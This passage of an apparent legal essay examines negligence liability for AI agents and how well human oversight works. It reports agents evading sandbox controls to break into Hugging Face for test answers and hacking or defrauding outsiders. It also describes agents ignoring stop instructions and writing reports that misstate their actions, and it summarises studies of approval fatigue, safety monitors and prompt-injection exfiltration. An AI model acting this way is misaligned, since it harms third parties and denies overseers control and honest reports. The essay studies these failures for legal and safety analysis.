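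On remoteness, hacking a server was arguably an abnormal and disproportionate step for an assistant that makes restaurant bookings. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave in unexpected ways, so an unexpected act is foreseeable. The group thought foreseeability would probably remain a problem without a narrower definition of the type of harm. Z's customers face an extra obstacle because their losses also depended on the identity thieves' crimes.

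### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months after IMDA published this hypothetical, a real agent broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the company whose researchers devised the five-level scale of autonomy, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

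In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and said it expected such incidents to become more common. The word "unprecedented" would help a defendant whose agent had done something similar before then, because courts judge breach by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after spinal injections in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The hospital was not negligent, since nobody knew of the danger in 1947. Doctors knew of it by 1954, so a hospital that made the same mistake then could not have relied on that defence. A company whose agent hacks a stranger's system today cannot rely on it either, because the danger is now known.

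OpenAI's own position was different even in July, because one of its teams had seen a model gain forbidden internet access in late May. The company now accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It had also run the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products. In a later experiment, its standard ChatGPT setup cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This evidence matters to breach and causation as well as foreseeability, because OpenAI already had a precaution that would probably have made a difference.

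The incident is weaker evidence that the deployer of an ordinary office agent should have foreseen a similar act. OpenAI's models were working on hacking problems with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that the company never intended to release. A deployer can no longer say that nobody could have imagined an agent breaking into an outside system, but it can still argue that this was very unlikely for an agent with a harmless job and normal safeguards. The precautions it owed depend partly on how likely the harm was.

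### How broadly to describe the harm

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its statement on 7 July, a few days before the break-in. Under its test, autonomous acts normally lead to liability, and the only exception is for acts of an unforeseeable kind. The test does not specify how broadly a court should define a kind of act.

The taskforce is more lenient when a criminal misuses an AI system. Slaughter and May, a law firm, report that it thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or the defendant should have prevented the misuse. Pinsent Masons add that the circumstances would have to be more extreme for general-purpose systems. The difference makes sense, because English law often treats another person's deliberate wrong as breaking the chain of causation, and an AI agent is not a person. Y therefore could not avoid liability simply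 by arguing that its agent chose to hack Z.

Legal scholars have also favoured a broad description. Gabriel Weil argues that, for proximate cause, it should be enough that a developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Herbosch similarly argues that liability for negligence more generally is possible if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Neither position defines how wide a category may be, and Abungu cites other researchers who expect judges to reach very different conclusions about the same accident.

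The result in Alice's case depends heavily on how the agent's act is described. An act described as broadly as "an agent does something unexpected and somebody loses money" is always foreseeable, while one described as narrowly as "an agent hacks a cloud provider at midnight to get card details for a class booking" never is. A description between these, such as "an agent gets round an access restriction to finish its task", excludes some accidents and is specific enough for a company to know what to test for. After the bug-fixing case and the events of July, a reasonable supplier of agents would have this kind of behaviour in mind.

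Abungu accepts a broad description and defends it by arguing that unpredictability results from what developers choose to build. He borrows the idea of an "abstraction choice" from Andrew Selbst and colleagues. An engineer who designs a coffee machine defines it by its inputs, water and beans, and its output, and ignores where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify a goal and let training find a way to reach it. They could use simpler models that people can understand, such as decision trees, but they usually prefer large neural networks because these perform better. They could also write more of the rules themselves instead of leaving a system to explore strategies that earn a reward. Because developers made these choices for accuracy and profit, he argues, they should not be allowed to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

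He considers three objections. The first is that complex systems are naturally unpredictable. He replies that ignoring known risks is still a choice. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on research to understand their models, which he regards as a late attempt to fix a problem they created. Finally, developers might say that the whole industry builds models this way, but courts have long held that following an industry's custom can be negligent.

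The first objection is stronger than Abungu allows. A decision tree can't do what a modern agent does, so for many tasks the real alternative is to build no agent. His argument is a good reason to hold developers accountable for the risks of their design, but knowing that a system is unpredictable isn't the same as foreseeing a particular kind of harm. The argument applies more easily to a deployer's choices, because a firm can keep the same agent and reduce its permissions or check it more often, usually at a modest cost. IMDA's group made a related point when it said that giving an agent more autonomy may mean foreseeing and accepting the risk of unintended behaviour.

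Abungu's proposal covers only claims against developers for personal injury by highly autonomous agents. In one of his examples, an agent that controls household devices turns on a stove while the resident is asleep, and a fire injures her. He wants judges at the duty stage to accept as a general matter that such agents can injure people through malfunction, misalignment (pursuing aims that conflict with what people want) or misuse. The developer could still argue to a jury that it took reasonable care or that this particular injury was unforeseeable. The proposal would not help Z or its customers, because nobody suffered a personal injury.

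The claim that "the unforeseen is foreseeable" has no obvious limit if it covers every loss an agent causes. A claimant would still have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, so the claim alone would not make liability strict. But defendants who were careless about one danger and then caused harm of a completely different kind would lose the protection of the remoteness rule. California's narrower rule bars defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously but lets them dispute foreseeability.

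A deployer can often guard against an agent going wrong without predicting how it will. A spending limit works whether the agent overpays because of a typing error, a forged invoice or a strange plan of its own. A minimum temperature for the heating works the same way, as does a rule in separate software that stops the agent from contacting systems unrelated to its job. These general limits are more useful when an agent is harder to predict, so its unpredictability can be a reason to expect more care from the deployer.

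### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant usually has to show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. Members of IMDA's group disagreed about how hard this would be with AI agents. Experts can examine ordinary code, though it costs money and the developer may refuse to hand it over. They would also have to examine the training data for the parts that a model has learned from data, and nobody can say in general how much data is enough. Some members thought proof would be uniquely difficult. Others thought courts could deal with the difficulty as they do in other complicated cases, partly by dividing responsibility between the parties.

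The UK taskforce expects "liability gaps" over proof of causation when autonomous systems make decisions, according to the Law Gazette. In CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026), the chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, called for proof to be made easier. The law firm Bristows, writing about the taskforce's draft, was more optimistic, saying that if a system hasn't recorded important inputs, judges can use the practical approaches they already take in other technical cases.

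When several causes combine, an existing rule can let a claimant recover from a defendant whose fault made a material contribution to the harm. The House of Lords applied it in *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956) in favour of a steelworker who became ill from breathing dust, only part of which was his employer's fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce's final statement covers this rule in more detail than its draft did. The rule fits harm that builds up gradually better than harm that happens all at once, such as a single wrong payment.

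American courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant who has made proof difficult. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw them drown. A lifeguard might have saved them and would have been a witness, so the California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A deployer who removes a human check and keeps no records has removed both a protection and a source of evidence. The same reasoning would support making the deployer prove that the check would not have helped.

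In many cases, though, a claimant doesn't need to know why the model made its mistake. The bookseller can show that a minimum temperature would have kept the pipes from freezing. If a reasonable firm would have set one, she has proved the causal link without explaining the model's reasoning. A claim that the developer trained the model badly would be harder, because she would have to show that different training would have prevented this particular error.

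### Losses that are only financial

Foreseeability is not enough when a stranger's loss is purely financial, as in the payments example. The bookseller can claim the profits she would have made on her ruined stock, because she lost them through damage to the stock. If the flood also closes the street and a café loses a week's customers, its owner will usually recover nothing, however predictable his loss was. Ramakrishnan traces the American rule to older cases such as *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender relied on a careless audit report that accountants had prepared for someone else. The court rejected the negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. Singapore is more flexible. Its highest court adopted a single test of duty for every kind of damage in *Spandeck* (2007), so the argument about Z would centre on proximity.

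Ramakrishnan thinks the American rule that there is no duty to prevent purely financial loss creates a "remedial black hole" for harm by AI agents. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to test whether its model would commit fraud. A user then tells an agent running on that model to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding a stranger. A human fraudster would have to pay the stranger, but the software can't be sued, and under the rule the developer owes the stranger no duty. The same problem can arise when a model repeatedly breaks into a company's database without damaging anything. The company may spend heavily on investigating and protecting itself, but it can't recover that money in tort.

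Ramakrishnan would solve this with the wider duty mentioned earlier, which would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He rejects a general duty to prevent financial loss, or even to prevent fraud by others, as too broad. Such a duty could expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former student used programming to cheat someone. An AI developer is more closely connected to its agent's fraud because it made the agent and its tendencies. Many developers have also promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour.

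Ramakrishnan relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). In that case, New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known that the employee was likely to commit fraud. A dissenting judge pointed out that the loss was purely financial. Ramakrishnan argues that fraud by AI agents is also foreseeable, because AI models have deceived people in tests. The duty he proposes would probably cover the hack in Alice's case, since a person who did the same would be committing a crime.

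He proposes this duty for developers and suggests that narrower versions might apply to others in the supply chain. The reasoning in the New York case could be used to apply it to deployers. If the management firm discovers that its agent has been inventing repair bills to charge tenants, and leaves it running, the firm is much like a bank that keeps an employee it has reason to distrust. A duty would be harder to justify if the firm had tested the agent, watched its early work and seen no sign of dishonesty.

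## What human supervision of agents catches and misses

In the payments example, human reviewers catch 60 percent of an agent's errors. In experiments published in 2026, people stopped between 13.6 percent and about 76 percent of the dangerous or unauthorised actions that researchers showed them. Under the Hand test, full review is worthwhile at the 60 percent catch rate when an error costs 10,000 euros. If reviewers caught only 13.6 percent, full review would prevent losses of just 27,200 euros a year, less than the 30,000 it costs, and a reasonable firm would look for a better precaution.

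### Automation bias and vigilance decrement

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteers had entered through. All 26 followed it, although half of them had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

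Vigilance decrement is the decline in attention during long periods of passive watching. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally moved twice its usual distance. They missed about one in six of these double steps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

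Approving an agent's requests is less passive because someone has to click each time, but the repetition also dulls attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation turns workers into supervisors, who gradually fall out of practice at the work they must take over when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Little research has measured this directly with agents so far, though one of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) complained of rusty coding skills.

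### Approving every action

Users accepted 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figure was 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9 percent of requests. To judge the supervision, we need to know how people respond to the dangerous requests.

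Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5 percent when they had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so people working on real systems may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make an automated alternative the default.

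People did much better in a shorter trial with more frequent problems. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these. Some of their approvals were probably deliberate, since most people were happy to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

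The information in an approval request also affects what people catch. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. They compared four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people using each.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
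|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it better could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, though they had good reason to be suspicious because half the requests in the test were unsafe.

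Many real approval requests are closer to the first row. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't be used to estimate how often users prevented one.

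Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because someone who keeps clicking "yes" may just be tired of being asked. A log full of approvals is therefore weak evidence that anyone was reviewing the agent's work.

### Checking finished work

Many people check an agent's result without reviewing the individual steps. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well this works by having 36 programmers each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence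 in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they found it, they also spent more of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, so counting clicks and keystrokes is a poor way to measure review.

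A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. With so few cases, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Speed, long chains and parallel agents

An agent can easily produce work faster than a person can assess it. In the best version of Hossain and colleagues' approval screen, reviewers took 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, a reviewer who does nothing else can make about 108 decisions an hour. She can't keep up with an agent that proposes 200 consequential actions an hour, or with four agents that propose 50 each. She would have to rush, let a queue build up, or leave some actions unreviewed.

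In a long chain of actions, a harmful one can look innocent. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

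A supervisor also cannot rely on the agent's own summary for a full account of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, but the reports were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

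People who run several tasks at once also have to reconstruct what each agent did while they were looking elsewhere. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised a web-browsing agent on three tasks simultaneously. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine attempts, while working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. No comparison group supervised one task at a time, so the study can't show how much of this was due to multitasking. In a later experiment, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

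People already supervise agents less on harder tasks. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, humans had some involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Method | What researchers have measured | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of every action | How often people refuse planted bad actions | How often they refuse them in their own work, with something at stake |
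| Human approval of selected actions | How well software picks out risky actions, and how people respond to them | Whether people stay alert over months of occasional requests |
| Monitoring with power to stop | How often people interrupt, and some success rates in experiments | How much harm they stop in time, and how many agents one person can watch |
| Limits that need no attention | Some automatic blocks in experiments | How much loss spending caps and narrow permissions prevent in ordinary businesses |

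The industry is moving toward having people approve only some of an agent's actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Claude Code used to require approval for every action by default, but since August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

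In the trial with 1,053 testers, this automated check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The check did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than Anthropic's employees wanted, missing 17 percent. Anthropic says the check isn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Yan also cites an outside benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

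Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Referring risky actions to people isn't enough if they then approve them. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved nearly half of the seven. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action. Of the 148 overreaching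 actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The weakness was in how people used the rules, since "never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered.

Asking people to approve a plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Some rejections were presumably matters of taste, but they suggest that people were reading the plans. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of supervision with 48 people and found that agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based ones. Those methods did less to help people stop a problematic action once it was under way.

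*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people watching an agent operate a website split their attention between its written plan and its actions on screen, which made them more likely to miss manipulative designs on the site.

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's messages. Anthropic interprets the difference as users shifting from approving each step to actively monitoring the work. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how many harmful actions users failed to notice.

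Supervisors must also be able to stop an agent in time. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks for confirmation only after an irreversible step is notifying its supervisors without giving them control over that step.

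Limits that don't depend on a person's attention avoid many of these problems. A spending cap works as well on the five-hundredth payment as on the first. An agent that can only save emails as drafts can't send one to the wrong person, and if an agent moves files to a recycling bin, its user has a chance to restore them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends building agents to prefer such reversible actions and reserving previews or approval for high-impact actions.

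Some experimental evidence supports automatic limits. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where a file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's restriction or that it can't assess. For one agent, the monitor cut the share of unsafe effects from 43.3 percent to 5 percent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

Simple limits are cruder. A cap of 500 euros per payment doesn't prevent a hundred wrong payments of 400 euros, so the firm also needs a daily cap. Caps also don't distinguish genuine invoices from forged ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, contains an agent's mistakes only if somebody has configured it correctly. Anthropic adds that each new capability needs more configuration. A log doesn't prevent mistakes by itself, but it can help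 someone find and reverse them.

### When the supervisor takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with little real control takes the blame for a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the control-room light showed only whether the system had signalled it to close. People also often apply Elish's idea to the safety driver in the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018.

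Requiring an employee to approve every action can easily put her in this position. Suppose the management firm has one person approve 300 requests a day from its agent, each showing only a line of code. If she approves one that turns off the heating in the wrong building, the log names her as the approver. But if she performs like Anthropic's testers late in their sessions, the job the firm designed gives her about a 5 percent chance of catching the error.

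Supervisors can be careless too. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to knowingly skipping checks and called it a "discipline problem". But an employer can usually reduce such carelessness by giving supervisors more time, fewer requests and better information.

People who think supervision can work generally argue for redesigning the supervisor's role. The Social Science Research Council, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that supervisors need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and have time to intervene. It also argues that oversight shouldn't depend on the user alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that organisations decide in advance which actions need sign-off and add a second reviewer for the most consequential ones. A second reviewer helps less if both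 reviewers see the same uninformative screen, since they are likely to miss the same things.

Feedback may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice could explain some of that, because participants were repeating the tasks. A deployer can test its own reviewers by planting harmless errors among an agent's real requests and recording how many they catch. It could then replace the assumed 60 percent in the payments example with a measured figure and judge whether the person approving the payments has a realistic chance of stopping a bad one.

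## How a court could define reasonable oversight of an agent

Suppose the payments firm plants errors among its agent's requests and finds that its reviewers catch 40 percent of them. The firm still doesn't know whether a court would accept that as reasonable oversight. IMDA's working group generally agreed that a company with too few safeguards in the area it controls falls below the standard of care, but found it hard to say how many are enough. After an accident, a claimant can nearly always point to one more check that would have helped. A court decides whether the deployer should have had that check by looking at what other deployers do, what official bodies recommend, what this deployer knew and what experts think was practicable.

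### Industry custom

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had received the forecast and taken shelter. The crews of the *Montrose* and *Hooper* had their own radios, but these didn't work, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them. Only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner had done no worse than most of its competitors.

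The tug owner lost anyway in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Learned Hand, who later devised the formula for weighing precautions, accepted that common practice is usually prudent. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A reliable radio was cheap and gave great protection. Some owners already thought one necessary, and Hand concluded that they were right and the others "too slack".

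The Restatement takes the same approach. As H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* explains, following a custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the defendant negligent. Medicine is an exception because professional custom sets the standard of care. A property manager who uses an agent has no comparable protection.

Customs for AI agents are new and changing quickly. Since Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, a deployer who lets the agent work without approving each step can argue that this is ordinary practice. That is some evidence of care, but a record of how the setting has performed in the deployer's own work would be better evidence. A claimant has a stronger argument from custom when a protection is cheap and some deployers already use it, as with the radios.

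*Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, accusing it of knowingly testing a dangerous product "without proper oversight or safety procedures". A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for problems that other major AI firms have also faced. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that defense would not defeat a negligence claim if the whole industry was testing carelessly. But Bonta compares the company's conduct to a public nuisance, which is a different wrong from negligence, so the case may end without a ruling on what reasonable oversight is.

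### Statutes, official guidance and technical standards

Violating a safety statute can be enough to establish a breach of the duty of care. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), people are negligent if, without excuse, they violate a statute designed to prevent the type of accident they cause and to protect people like the victim. Section 15 lists the excuses, which include taking reasonable care to comply. Suppose a statute required a person to approve every command an AI agent sends to a city's water system. If a utility skipped the approval without an excuse and flooded a house, it would be negligent, and the court would not weigh the burden of getting approval. English courts instead ask whether Parliament meant to give victims a claim, and if it didn't, the violation is at most evidence of negligence.

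Violating a statute hurts a defendant much more than complying with it helps. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, courts treat regulatory standards as minimums, so meeting them is only evidence of care. Under a New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry codes and government standards likewise "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive". The water utility could therefore obey the statute by having one employee approve 2,000 commands a day and still be negligent.

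Official guidance can nevertheless give strong protection for a time. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered hearing loss among workers in knitting factories. A government code of practice had set a noise limit of 90 decibels, averaged over the working day. The court accepted that a reasonable employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, and gave the average employer until 1990 to introduce better protection. Larger employers became liable earlier because, as the Law Gazette's *Health and safety at work* reports, their greater resources and research had led them to recognise by 1983 that the limit was no longer acceptable. A company that runs thousands of agents and records their errors may similarly discover that official guidance is inadequate long before a small firm could.

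Three voluntary documents are likely to come up in cases about AI agents. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out how an organisation should govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. Singapore's model framework for agentic AI covers agents specifically, including limits on what they can access and points at which a person must approve an action. American courts generally treat recommendations like these as a form of custom.

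Htin wants courts to give standards more weight by treating adherence to any widely recognised standard as prima facie evidence of reasonable care, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it. Companies would then know in advance what to do, and judges would not have to decide which standard is best.

The NIST and ISO documents mostly concern how an organisation manages risk, and do not specify what a particular agent should be able to access. A certified firm may assess and document its risks and still give its agent access to every customer's data. Its certificate would be reasonable evidence of how it manages AI in general, but weak evidence that the agent needed that access.

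### Policies, warnings and expert evidence

A deployer's own rules can be used as evidence against it. If the payments firm requires a manager to approve refunds above 200 euros, that policy is evidence that the firm recognised a risk and considered the precaution practical. If its agent then refunds 5,000 euros without approval, the firm has to explain why it ignored the policy. American courts generally admit internal rules as evidence but don't treat them as the legal standard, since doing so would give firms a reason to write weak rules or none. Following the policy is a poor defence if the policy was careless.

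Warnings from the developer affect what a deployer should have foreseen. IMDA's group suggested that model developers disclose how often a model asks a person for confirmation and any gaps in its ability to follow instructions. A deployer who has read that an agent sometimes skips confirmation can't claim that such a failure was unforeseeable. A general statement that agents may act unpredictably is much less useful because it doesn't help anyone choose a precaution. The group also thought developers should not overstate an agent's reliability and then rely on a broad disclaimer. A deployer who reasonably believed an overstated claim has a better defence.

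Experts can tell a court what similar firms do and what a missing control would have cost. In the noise case, the trial judge weighed expert evidence together with documents and witnesses' accounts. In a case about an agent, experts could also rerun the task to see how often the agent fails, but as with the payments firm's tests, they would learn little about rare failures from a few hundred runs. The developer may have changed or withdrawn the model before the trial. To limit hindsight, a court can have experts start with the deployer's test results, permissions and incident reports from before the accident.

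### Four tests for oversight

A court could organise this evidence using an approach that IMDA's group discussed, which matches human involvement to the risk of each action. A deployer would monitor routine, low-risk actions and deal with exceptions, while a person would have to authorise more significant decisions. The management firm's agent could answer tenants and book plumbers by itself, but would need approval to turn off the heating in winter.

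Graduated oversight can also include checks after an action, as long as someone can still reverse it. In one of the group's examples, a company's agents buy goods under contracts that let the company cancel within a week, and people review the purchases weekly. That review could be adequate even though nobody approves the purchases in advance.

A judge can apply this test without understanding how a model works. The court needs to know what the action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who checked it. The test also suits growing autonomy better than requiring approval of every action, which the group thought would become harder to sustain as agents become faster and more complex.

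But somebody has to sort the actions by risk. If the agent does the sorting, it may recognise an action as high-impact and take it anyway, as Alice's assistant did. Sorting actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. And once an action has caused harm, it is easy to think the danger was obvious beforehand, so a list of restricted actions that the deployer wrote in advance is useful evidence.

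Htin's proposal focuses on the person doing the checking. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned someone to oversee a system without designing the job around human limits, especially for high-risk uses. He recommends existing design guides, such as a list of 36 questions from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. He also draws on a classification of human roles by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. Some of these roles deliberately slow a decision down. For example, a judge might have to write out reasons for a sentence before seeing the software's risk score. In other roles, the person is a backstop and needs a clear signal when the model is working outside the conditions it was trained for.

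Deployers would also have to train people to handle failures. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they could not recover.

Htin proposes a second duty for developers, who would have to show that their systems are technically robust. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer proved it had followed a recognised process for managing risk. Deployers would not face this presumption. *Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") already lets courts infer carelessness from an accident that normally happens only when someone has been careless, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. Htin's presumption goes further, because agents make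 unexplained mistakes even when their developers have been careful. His justification is that a developer can make a system understandable for less than it would cost all its customers to oversee one that isn't.

Under his third duty, developers and deployers would monitor a system after release and report its failures. Once a type of failure had appeared often enough in the central database he proposes, a company could no longer claim that it was unforeseeable.

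Htin's duty for deployers lets a judge ask practical questions, such as how many decisions the reviewer faced, what her screen showed and whether she had practised for a failure. These facts existed before the accident, so hindsight distorts them less. But Htin goes too far in saying that if a deployer skips the design steps to save money and harm follows, the breach will be "mathematically evident". A claimant would still have to show that a better design would have prevented enough harm to justify its cost, and at least one redesigned display helped people find errors faster without making them meaningfully more accurate. The duty also becomes less useful as autonomy grows. If a firm removes its reviewer altogether, the court has no reviewer's job to assess and needs another test to decide whether there should have been a reviewer.

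A court could also ask whether a competent human doing the task would have made the same mistake. Judges are used to such comparisons, and the dissenting judge proposed one in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about trading software. A glitch had led two companies' programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known of the mistake, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trade. The case concerned contract law and programs that followed fixed rules, but the dissent's method could also apply to an agent that takes a person's place.

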